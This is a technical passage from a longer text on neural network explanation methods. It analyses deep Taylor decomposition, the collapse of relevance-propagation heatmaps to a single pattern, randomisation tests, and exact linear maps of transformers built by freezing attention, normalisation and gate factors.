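| The input | (0, 0) | 1.6, −0.6 | Basic |
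| The input, keeping only entries with positive weights | (0.75, 1) | 1, 0 | Positive-only |
| The input, doubling entries with positive weights | (0.46, 0.62) | 1.23, −0.23 | Gamma (γ = 1) |

All four root points lie on the line where this unit's gate flips. Moving along the weights leads to the nearest one. The advantage of the positive-only direction is that it never makes a non-negative input negative, so the root point remains a possible output of the ReLU layer below. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommended the positive-only rule for hidden layers and a different rule for the first layer, depending on the range of the inputs. With the squared-weight rule in the first layer, this combination divides the example network's output differently again, giving scores of (0.36, 0.64).

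#### How much do the root points constrain the scores?

Sixt and Landgraf examined this derivation in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) and concluded that it can justify almost any explanation. A root point outside the input's linear region may have a gradient unrelated to the gradient at the input. They proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region of valid root points, which can be tiny in a deep network.

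The rest of their argument depends on whether the root points move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed, the whole recursion reduces to

relevance at x = relevance at x̃ + gradient × (x − x̃).

The method was meant to be more stable than the gradient, but when the root point is zero and has no relevance, it only gives gradient times input.

If the root points do move, their movement affects the scores, and the theory doesn't restrict it. The example network shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the hidden layer's root point is (0, 0) at the current input, so that h₁ has a relevance of 2. In general, this relevance is R₁ = h₁ − h̃₁, where h̃₁ is the root point's first coordinate. The next step back differentiates R₁ with respect to the inputs. We can choose any function h̃₁ that equals 0 when h₂ = 1:

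| Choice of h̃₁ | Gradient of R₁ | Root point for R₁ | Shares of x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 1.2, 0.8 |
| 0.75 × (h₂ − 1) | (0, 1.25) | (2, −0.6) | 0, 2 |
| −4/3 × (h₂ − 1) | (1.67, 0) | (0.8, 1) | 2, 0 |

All three choices agree at the current input and conserve the relevance of 2, and the last two root points lie strictly inside the input's linear region. Yet h₁ can pass all its relevance to x₂ or all of it to x₁, depending on the choice.

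The standard rules avoid this freedom by assuming that qⱼ is constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that qⱼ can't be constant for all inputs, since a different input may lead to a completely different output. Under the positive-only rule, for example, h₁ receives the whole output, h₁ − h₂, so q₁ = 1 − h₂/h₁. This is ½ at the current input but changes whenever h₂/h₁ does.

They also tested whether the rules' root points are valid in practice, using a random network with three layers of ten units and 1,000 random inputs. A root point in the right region must have the same gradient as the input. Every rule produced some root points that failed this test, and for the gamma rule with γ = 1 only 38.7% passed. Some root points even had exactly the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points couldn't explain that output.

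Two possible repairs don't work either. Montavon and colleagues suggested restricting biases to zero or below, so that the origin is always a root. But if all the biases are negative, every unit is off at the origin and the gradient there is zero, so the origin lies in a different region from any input with a positive output. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the regions, but each layer would add another order of derivatives.

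Given this critique, a user can't defend one set of scores over another by citing the Taylor theorem, though the scores could still be useful. Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values, but no comparable result exists for deep Taylor decomposition. In a 2019 overview of relevance propagation, Montavon and others leave part of the choice to the user and advise researchers to ask what kind of explanation people find easiest to understand.

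### The squared-weight rule and capacity

The squared-weight rule's matrix has entries pᵢⱼ² / Σₖpₖⱼ². This is the matrix D that carries capacity backward in Donier's pseudo-random limit, including the normalisation of its columns. For L layers,

relevance(inputs) = D₁D₂…D_L × relevance(last features)

capacity(inputs) = D₁D₂…D_L × capacity(last features).

Relevance and capacity calculations differ in their starting vectors. Relevance starts from an output value, which depends on the input, while capacity starts from the number of constraints that training places on each of the last features. In the example network, the output of 1 gives each of these features a relevance of ½. Each feature also has a capacity of ½ when one trainable parameter multiplies the network's output direction, so both calculations return (0.5, 0.5).

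Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output and changes the relevance scores to (1, 1), while the capacities stay the same. Letting training set both output weights freely raises both capacities to 1 but leaves the relevance scores at (2, 1).

Because D doesn't depend on the input, using the squared-weight rule in every layer always gives the same pattern of scores, and only their overall size changes. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this by using the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, so its matrices match Donier's only in the first layer.

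Deriving relevance requires only the choice of the nearest root point, whereas deriving capacity requires pseudo-random gates and i.i.d. inputs. Changing the units of an input reveals the difference. Measuring x₁ in units half as large reduces its share of h₁'s relevance from 36% to 12%. If the only constraint involves h₁, the same change raises the capacity of x₁ from 0.36 to 0.69, as in the linear model, because the inputs no longer have equal variances and D no longer propagates capacity correctly. The change doesn't affect the basic, gamma, alpha-beta and positive-only rules, because they use the product of input and weight, which stays the same.

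Sensitivity analysis, another relevance method described by Montavon and colleagues, corresponds to the opposite end of Donier's scale. It makes relevance proportional to the squared gradient. In the example, this gives shares of 0.02 and 0.98, the same as the capacities with linear activations.

### Backward paths as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a different foundation, without root points. It describes a backward pass as a game between two players, whom we can call Plus and Minus. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's 2025 proof that a ReLU network's output equals the value of such a game.

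The version for gradients is called the Stopping Game. The player called Plus starts at the output, and play moves back one layer per round. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop and score nothing, or continue to a random unit in the layer below, chosen with probability proportional to the absolute weight of the connection. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. At the input, the player whose turn it is gains the input's value if it is positive, and loses that amount relative to the opponent if it is negative. Continuing is better than stopping exactly when the unit's weighted sum is positive, so the best strategy reproduces the ReLU gates.

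Each path also has a weight that undoes the division used to turn connection weights into probabilities. Multiplying a path's probability by this weight gives the product of the absolute connection weights along the path. The gradient is the difference between the sum of these products over paths that reach an input on Plus's turn and the sum over paths that reach it on Minus's turn.

The Routing Game produces the alpha-beta rule. Here the players choose where to go next, and they receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. At the standard setting, the best strategy selects each input with a probability proportional to its contribution, considering positive and negative contributions separately. Paths gain a factor of α for each positive step and β for each negative one. Multiplying the difference between the two players' totals by the output gives the alpha-beta scores. For the example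 network, the totals are:

| Game and input | Plus's turn | Minus's turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping Game, x₁ | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Stopping Game, x₂ | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Routing Game (α = 2, β = 1), x₁ | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Routing Game (α = 2, β = 1), x₂ | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

The separate totals keep the near-cancellation between the two paths from x₁ visible, whereas the final scores hide it.

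Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition justifies the positive-only rule but not the general alpha-beta rule, which the games also cover. A stabilising ε becomes an option to leave the game, which players take more often at units with weak contributions. The games explain what each rule calculates, but they don't establish which rule is right. The paper presents these results as representations and acknowledges that a network's architecture doesn't determine which game to play. At a skip connection, for example, the Routing Game sends half the relevance along each branch, and a different split would change the scores without changing the forward values.

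A practical benefit is that two backward calculations can be compared path by path. The Hellinger distance between their path distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no path, and a single backward pass can compute it. Replacing trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, increased this distance as soon as the first layer was replaced, though the final maps sometimes changed much less. On a vision transformer, alpha-beta maps kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals even after every layer had been randomised. This suggests that the maps are insensitive to the output, a problem that affects several relevance rules.

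The games also suggest new rules. Reducing the bonus for randomness concentrates relevance on the strongest contributions. At h₁, halving it changes the split between x₁ and x₂ from 60:40 to 69:31, because the probabilities become proportional to the squared contributions. This and other settings were tuned on separate images. On 565 test photographs, with the same vision transformer for every method, the best version scored 0.71 for placing relevance inside the object's outline, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method and 0.51 for the untuned alpha-beta rule.

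The same version did worse than an existing relevance rule for transformers on a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. It scored 7.48 against 6.43, where lower is better. Its maps were also more than four times as sensitive to small changes in the image as those of the untuned rule.

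## Why do some backward rules ignore the output they are meant to explain?

A classifier gives a photograph a separate score for each class, so an explanation of the "cat" score should differ from an explanation of the "dog" score. Several relevance rules produce nearly identical explanations for both. Sixt and colleagues found this problem when they used the positive-only rule to explain the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. They traced it to the rule's propagation matrices, which have no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices together gives almost the same pattern of relevance scores for every output.

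### The shrinking cone

The theorem concerns a sequence of matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … with no negative entries, where A₁ belongs to the layer next to the input. If the sequence converges to a matrix with no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns, the product A₁A₂…A_L approaches a matrix of rank one as L grows.

A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by a starting vector r gives c × (γᵀr), where γᵀr is a single number. Explaining a different output means changing r, which can change the size and sign of the scores but not their pattern, c. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the difference in size. If the rule also conserves relevance, the columns of every matrix sum to 1. All columns of the limit then equal c, and input i receives the same fraction cᵢ of any output.

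The proof is geometric. The columns of A₁ have no negative entries, so they span a cone within one corner of the space. Each column of A₁A₂ is a sum of columns of A₁ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. Each further matrix produces a cone inside the previous one. Sixt and colleagues prove that the widest angle between any two columns never grows and, under the theorem's conditions, shrinks to zero. They exclude perpendicular columns because two such columns have no non-zero entries in the same position, so the multiplication does not mix them. The identity matrix is the extreme case, since it leaves every vector unchanged.

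The example network's squared-weight matrix D, with rows (0.36, 0.64) and (0.64, 0.36), shows how fast this happens. Suppose we stack copies of the hidden layer and start with a relevance of 1 on either the first or the second unit of the top layer.

| Layers crossed | Scores from the first unit | Scores from the second unit | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.36, 0.64) | (0.64, 0.36) | 31° |
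| 2 | (0.539, 0.461) | (0.461, 0.539) | 9° |
| 3 | (0.489, 0.511) | (0.511, 0.489) | 2.5° |
| 5 | (0.499, 0.501) | (0.501, 0.499) | 0.2° |

D leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged and multiplies (1, −1) by −0.28, its second eigenvalue. The two starting vectors differ by (1, −1), so after five layers only 0.28⁵, or about 0.2%, of the difference remains. Sixt and colleagues simulated larger matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, random non-negative matrices collapsed to a single direction, within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this only a little.

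### Skip connections and capacity

Skip connections slow the collapse, but the effect depends on how much relevance takes the skip path. If half of the relevance skips each layer, the propagation matrix is (I + D)/2. Each layer then multiplies the difference by 0.36, leaving 0.6% of it after five layers.

The difference doesn't shrink to zero if each layer moves a smaller share as the network gets deeper. With the matrix I + (D − I)/L, each of L layers multiplies the difference by 1 − 1.28/L. About 23% of the difference remains with five layers and 27% with 50, and the limit is e^(−1.28), or about 28%. The theorem doesn't apply because these matrices approach the identity as L grows.

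Capacity propagation uses the same matrices in Donier's pseudo-random limit, so it collapses in the same way. In a deep, fully connected network without skip connections, every feature in the last layer would divide its capacity among the inputs in the same proportions. The constraints that training places on those features would then affect only the total capacity. The collapse is less damaging for capacity than for relevance, because capacity describes an architecture rather than a particular output. But the calculation couldn't distinguish between two tasks that constrain different features.

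The collapse across positions is much slower in convolutional networks with small filters, because capacity spreads only a short distance and distant starting points still give different patterns. The residual weights of size 1/√L that Donier recommends also limit the collapse, because they produce matrices like those that keep 28% of the difference in the example.

### Why signs matter

The theorem covers the positive-only rule, the squared-weight rule and deep Taylor decomposition, which combines them. It doesn't cover the basic rule, whose matrices contain negative entries.

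Suppose we stack five copies of the example's hidden layer, with all gates open. If we add up the absolute sizes of all paths from a top unit to each input, both inputs get 2.69, whichever top unit we start from. If we keep the signs, the paths from the first unit add up to (0.6, 0.8) and those from the second to (0.8, −0.6), which are still perpendicular. All the information about which unit we are explaining is in the cancellation between positive and negative paths, which a rule without negative entries can't represent.

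DeepLIFT preserves its dependence on the output by exchanging information between its scores for upward and downward changes. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange to test its effect, the two chains of matrices ran independently and both collapsed towards rank one. This happened even to the chain of negative weights, because multiplying its matrices in pairs gives matrices with no negative entries, like those in the other chain.

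### Tests on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested the rules on VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-50, which classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and on a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, which classifies CIFAR-10 images. They used three tests and 200 validation images.

The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the rules that collapse and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

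Adebayo and others proposed the parameter-randomisation test in 2018. It replaces trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. An explanation of the network's output should change as the network loses what it learned. The methods fell into the same two groups as before, and one group's maps stayed almost identical even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, as a rank-one matrix would allow, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each map with its inverse.

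The cosine test measures the collapse directly by starting the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and computing the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer below. For every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the cosine converged to at least 0.99, though convergence was weaker for one alpha-beta setting on VGG-16. With the positive-only rule, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network, so the problem doesn't require great depth. In convolutional layers, however, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position, so two maps can still differ in how bright each region is when the cosine is 1. This matters for the mixed rules below.

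The theorem doesn't cover all of the methods that failed. PatternAttribution, for example, partly replaces each weight vector with an estimate of the signal that the unit detects. These estimates tend to point along the direction in which a layer's inputs vary most, so successive layers favour the same direction. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, which makes that pass non-linear.

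The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also collapsed, although its matrices contain negative entries. A rough calculation suggests why. Take a layer with n inputs of equal size, n units and random Gaussian weights, and two starting vectors with the same total. If α − β = 1, the layer multiplies the difference between them by about

√((π(α² + β²) − 1)/n).

For n = 64, the factor is 0.18 for the positive-only rule and 0.48 for α = 2 and β = 1, so the difference still fades while the total stays the same. With α = 5 and β = 4, the factor is 1.4 and the difference does not fade. Sixt and colleagues found that this setting collapsed less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps, and that it still collapsed considerably on ResNet-50, which has wider layers.

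They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the failure. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so users can easily blame the network for a strange one. Standard image collections also mostly show one object per photograph, and users rarely ask for an explanation of a class that isn't there. The failure may do little harm for some purposes. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features can be enough to predict the disease, and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

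### Mixing and subtracting rules

Practitioners had already found that mixing rules made maps more specific to a class. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) tested the usual mixture, called a composite rule. It applies the basic or epsilon rule to the dense layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Near the input it can use a "flat" rule, which spreads a unit's relevance evenly over its inputs.

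They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object. The test used VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a smaller network on about 10,000 photographs that could show several kinds of object. They first checked that both networks relied mainly on the object: covering it lowered the class score more than covering the background did. The composite rule placed relevance on the object more accurately than a single rule applied throughout. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, it also gave different maps for the two animals.

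Sixt and colleagues agree that the maps change, but find that the collapse begins again as soon as the backward pass reaches the convolutional layers. The score of pixel i is then approximately

Σ over ℓ of s_ℓ × cᵢ_ℓ,

where ℓ runs over the positions in the last convolutional layer. The dense layers determine the strengths s_ℓ, which depend on the output. The patterns cᵢ_ℓ do not. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a last convolutional layer with 8 × 8 positions, where the output can change the brightness of 64 overlapping regions but not the details highlighted inside each one. A composite map can therefore show roughly where the evidence for a class is, and Kohlbrenner's boxes test exactly that. It can't show which edges or textures in that place distinguish one class from another.

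ResNet-50 loses even the coarse choice. The layer before the output averages over all positions, so the backward pass gives every position the same vector. The last convolutional stage has only 7 × 7 positions, so a few filters of width three can mix them all.

Contrastive relevance propagation instead computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, rescales both and subtracts one from the other. This removes the shared pattern c and leaves the small difference that the collapse hasn't yet erased. In the five-layer example, each remaining score is only 0.0017. A related method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, subtracts at the last dense layer, which introduces negative entries there. Sixt and colleagues point out that a few more dense layers below it would make the maps insensitive to the class again.

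### A map that follows the question but not the answer

One benchmark seemed to contradict this. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Because the scenes were generated, they knew which pixels belonged to the object each question was about. Their network answered 98% of these simple questions correctly.

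The best relevance method used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer. On average it placed 85% of its relevance on the right object, compared with 43% for gradient times input. Using the epsilon rule in all dense layers gave worse results. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same benchmark, so the figures are optimistic for all of them. They suggested that the collapse might matter only in networks with very many layers.

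Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 maps under two changes. The maps looked the same when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one, but highlighted other regions when they asked a different question about the same scene.

The theorem allows both results. The pattern c doesn't depend on the starting vector but does depend on the forward pass, because the positive-only rule uses the units' values. This network combines its representation of the question with every pair of image positions, so a new question changes the units' values and therefore c. The maps show which parts of the scene became active in response to the question. The maps would stay the same if someone retrained the last layer to answer "cube" wherever it now answers "sphere", so good localisation is weak evidence that a map explains an answer.

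### What do randomisation tests measure?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended relevance propagation by criticising the tests that randomise a network's weights. They found that guided backpropagation and several relevance rules did badly on these tests but well on one that blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image and measured how far the class score fell. The gradient and two related methods did better on randomisation but clearly worse on blurring.

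They argue that a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent result on the randomisation test. This is because structural similarity contains a term for how two maps vary together, which is close to zero for unrelated random patterns. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise because of shattering, so part of their apparent success on the test may have nothing to do with explaining the network.

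They also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation. The lower layers keep their trained weights, and if those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can. Strongly active units also tend to remain important whatever random weights follow. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of values, and every value in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 6%. Skip connections preserve even more. When the team randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so there was little reason to expect the explanation to change.

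The same paper reviews earlier objections to the randomisation test. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, fails the test if only the sizes of the scores are compared but passes if their signs are kept. Other researchers found that the same method could pass or fail depending on the task. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

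That is a sound objection to ranking, but it doesn't justify the rules that collapse. Noise makes two maps less similar, so it can't account for similarities close to 1. Shared lower layers explain why maps for different classes have something in common, but they don't explain why these rules produce almost identical maps when the gradient, computed through the same layers, doesn't. The cosine test doesn't randomise the network or use structural similarity, so most of these criticisms don't apply to it.

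The good results on the blurring test are also compatible with collapse. If a photograph shows one object, blurring its most active features will usually lower the score of the correct class, so a map of active features passes the test even if the map would be the same for every other class. Detecting collapse would require comparing how blurring the same patches affects the scores of two competing classes.

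Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer a different explanation for the low sensitivity to random weights. They prove limits on the size of alpha-beta scores that don't depend on the size of the weights, whereas their limit for gradients is a product of weight norms. For the positive-only rule, the scores add up to at most 1 if the starting vector does. But this limit doesn't determine the pattern of the scores, since the identity matrix obeys it too and never collapses. For α = 2 and β = 1 in a network of 16 layers, the limit allows scores to range over about three billion, so it hardly restricts them.

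They also measured how stable the maps are when averaged over altered copies of an image. After rescaling, two such averages differed two to five times as much for the gradient as for the positive-only rule. The positive-only rule's stability is useful, but it doesn't establish that its maps are better explanations, since a rule that disregards the later layers has fewer sources of variation.

### Different paths, similar maps

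The path distributions in *Playing the Network Backward* show more precisely where dependence on the output is lost. In the five-layer example, no path starts at both the first and second top units, so the Hellinger distance between their path distributions is 1, the maximum. Their input scores nevertheless differ by only 0.2%. The backward calculation depends on the output, but adding up all the paths that end at the same input removes nearly all of that dependence.

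Randomising trained networks gave a similar contrast. The distance levelled off near the value for a completely random network, and across individual images it was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. A user could therefore compute the distance to detect changes in a model that leave its heatmap unchanged. Doing so does not make the heatmap more informative, and the paper acknowledges that the heatmap still fails the randomisation test.

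Rank-one collapse doesn't explain all the similarity that remains. It keeps changes in the upper layers from affecting the pattern c, but randomising the whole network also replaces the lowest layers, which determine c. Even then, the epsilon rule's maps on VGG-16 had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals. The rule is close to the gradient times the input, so the correlation probably remains because both maps contain the same photograph as a factor.

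### Which transformer rules does this affect?

Sixt and colleagues tested no transformers, so whether their theorem applies to them depends mostly on the signs in each rule's matrices. Attention weights are never negative, and each token's weights sum to 1. A method that only multiplies attention matrices therefore falls under the theorem if each layer keeps mixing tokens. In a language model where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the fixed pattern c puts all its weight on the first token. This agrees with Herasimchyk and colleagues' result for infinitely deep networks.

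The other weight matrices in a transformer have entries of both signs. Rules that hold the attention weights and normalisation factors constant and then apply the basic or epsilon rule keep those signs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The gamma rule, which researchers also use on transformers, can fall on either side. For the example's second hidden unit at x = (2, 1), the fraction of relevance that goes to x₂ moves towards zero as γ grows:

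| γ | Fraction for x₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | −0.56 |
| 2 | −0.14 |
| 100 | −0.004 |

*Playing the Network Backward* tuned AttnLRP, a set of relevance rules designed for attention, to locate objects with a vision transformer. The tuned version used γ = 0.05 in the linear layers, which makes it close to the basic rule. The same study tuned the plain gamma rule to γ = 2. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan used values of 100 and 1,000, which make the rule almost identical to the positive-only one. Large values of γ and the alpha-beta rule are therefore most at risk of collapse.

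The alpha-beta rule's maps changed the least of any method's when the researchers completely randomised the vision transformer. But complete randomisation can't separate collapse from the influence of the image, whereas the cosine test can, using only two backward passes from different random vectors. If the resulting maps have the same pattern over the whole input, the rule can't explain why the model preferred one output to another.

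## Can a transformer be written exactly as a linear map, and what does that show?

Unlike a ReLU network without biases, a transformer multiplies signals by factors that vary smoothly with the input, so multiplying its ordinary Jacobian by the input generally gives the wrong output. But if we compute those factors for a particular text and then hold them constant, the remaining computation is linear and still reproduces the output for that text. Several methods for explaining language models use some version of this approach. They differ in which factors they hold constant, and therefore in what they can explain.

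### Freezing the factors

A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector called its embedding. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to its input.

To collect information for position j, attention computes a query W_Q xⱼ for that position and a key W_K xᵢ for every position i that it can draw on. The attention score sⱼᵢ is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

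Aⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ).

Position j receives Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ W_V xᵢ, a weighted average of the vectors W_V xᵢ, called values. The values are linear in the block's input vectors, but the weights Aⱼᵢ aren't.

Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, r(x), which keeps signals on a similar scale from layer to layer. In the feed-forward blocks, many models replace ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish, which multiplies z by a gate, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

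| Operation | Output | Factor to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ W_V xᵢ | The attention weights Aⱼᵢ |
| Normalisation | x / r(x) | The size r(x) |
| Swish | σ(z) × z | The gate σ(z) |

With these factors frozen, every layer is a matrix that acts on all the positions together, and so is the product of the layers. Collecting the parts of this product that multiply each token's embedding gives one matrix per token:

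y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ.

The formula requires layers to have no biases, which is true of many open models. Each matrix depends on the whole text, since every token can influence the attention weights. The matrices can be computed as derivatives, without multiplying out the layers by hand. Deep-learning software has a "detach" operation, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden applies this operation to all three kinds of factor and calls the result the detached Jacobian.

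Requiring the linear map to be exact doesn't determine which factor to freeze. The feed-forward units of Llama 3 multiply the Swish of one linear function, u, by a second linear function, w. Golden freezes the Swish factor, which leaves the output linear in w. But since Swish(u) is u × σ(u), one could instead freeze σ(u) × w, which leaves the output linear in u. Both versions reproduce the unit's output exactly, yet they credit it to different weights and possibly to different tokens.

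### What the matrices look like

Golden tested the method on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek, Phi, Mistral and OLMo models. The output y was the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian gave a much less accurate reconstruction. The matrices are large, but computing them is practical for short texts. An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries, so each token's matrix has 9.4 million, and computing the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

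Golden studied the matrices with the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term maps the input's component along one direction to a proportional amount of one output direction, and its singular value gives its strength. The stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, indicates how many terms matter. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.02. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in a Qwen model and 1.06 in a Llama model, so a single term accounted for nearly all of the sum of squares.

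The strongest directions often correspond to recognisable words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decoded to candidate next words such as "most" and "first", while the strongest input directions decoded to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions in early layers were unintelligible, but recognisable concepts were clear by layer 25.

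The output words are weaker evidence than they seem, because the terms Jᵢxᵢ must add up to the output vector, which already favours the likely next tokens. If each matrix has one dominant output direction, at least some of those directions must point towards these tokens. The reconstruction does not constrain the input directions in this way, so their resemblance to words in the prompt is more informative.

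Golden also used the matrices to steer a model's text. Golden computed the detached Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" up to an intermediate layer, multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by it, and blended the result into the model's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. This does show that they contain directions that influence the model. But a matrix with a stable rank close to 1 produces an output in nearly the same direction whatever it multiplies, so steering with it is similar to adding a fixed vector, an established technique. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a matrix computed for one text describes how the model processes another.

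### Exact reconstruction and wrong predictions

For any function, the output at a single nonzero input can be written exactly as a linear map of that input. For example, if a function always returns 5, we can write its output at x = 2 as 2.5 × 2. If we keep the factor 2.5 fixed, the map is exact at x = 2 but predicts 7.5 at x = 3, where the function still returns 5. The small reconstruction error therefore confirms that the algebra and the software are correct, but not that the map describes how the output would change if the input changed.

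Normalisation behaves much like this constant function. If we double a vector, normalisation returns the same result, whereas the frozen version's output doubles.

With Swish, the frozen map can get even the direction of a change wrong. At z = −2, the gate is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The frozen map predicts that raising z to −1 would raise the output to −0.12. The true output falls to −0.27, because the derivative at z = −2 is −0.09, while the gate is positive. A unit in this range therefore passes back a score that correctly gives its contribution to the output but has the wrong sign for predicting small changes.

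The research company Arcadia Science (2025) traces exact linear maps of this kind back to ReLU networks without biases. Those networks apply the same matrix throughout a region of inputs, but a transformer has no such regions because almost any change of input alters its attention weights, gates and normalisation factors. Golden states that the matrices for nearby inputs are extremely different, although an earlier version of the paper called language models "locally linear" in its title.

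Golden suggests that this limit matters less for language, because real inputs are embeddings of actual tokens, never points between them. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how the model produced one output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a different word would have changed the output. Replacing a word moves the embedding a long way, and the new text has its own set of matrices, so the old ones can't reliably predict the result.

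### What conservative propagation keeps

The same three kinds of factor had already come up in work on relevance propagation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in two places, normalisation and attention.

When relevance is computed as gradient times input, LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, passes back only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance it receives, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 1, the fraction is about one millionth. It is this small because rescaling the input barely changes the output, so the derivative in the direction of the input is almost zero.

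Suppose we tell a transformer that Bob has a blue key and Alice a red one, then ask it for the colour of Bob's key. One attention head could look up the answer using a query q that is 1 for Bob and −1 for Alice. The attention key at each colour encodes the owner, so it is 1 at blue and −1 at red. The values are also 1 for blue and −1 for red. The scores are then q and −q. For Bob, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, which means "blue". For any query, the output is tanh(q).

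If we treat the values, keys and query as separate inputs, the methods divide this output as follows.

| Method | Values | Keys | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.762 | 0 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.381 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.591 |

In this example, gradient times input assigns relevance that totals more than twice the output. Ali and colleagues trace such errors to the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that attention averages. The covariance here is 0.42, and it enters the total twice, once through the keys and once through the query.

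Their method, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants and then applies gradient times input. This restores the correct total but leaves the query with no relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations didn't apply relevance rules to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. If one passes relevance through those functions unchanged, which is equivalent to freezing their gates, token i receives

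aᵀJᵢxᵢ,

where a holds the output weights for the token that the model predicts. Apart from any share that biases take, the relevance scores are then the contributions that the detached Jacobian gives.

Leaving out the query is a serious omission, because changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the question flips the output from 0.76 to −0.76, and setting the query to zero removes the output entirely. A frozen map contains the attention weights without what produced them, so it can show that the answer came from "blue" but not why the head attended to "blue" instead of "red". *Playing the Network Backward* also freezes attention, and describes the result as an explanation of the network conditioned on the attention pattern that occurred. In a real model, "Bob" could still receive some relevance through its values in other heads, but not for its role in this lookup.

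Freezing helps in practice. When the same study let ordinary gradients pass through the attention blocks, its score for placing relevance on the right object fell from 0.71 to 0.62. That test used photographs, and the result may not carry over to language models, whose prompts often contain words that mainly direct attention elsewhere.

### Passing relevance through the softmax

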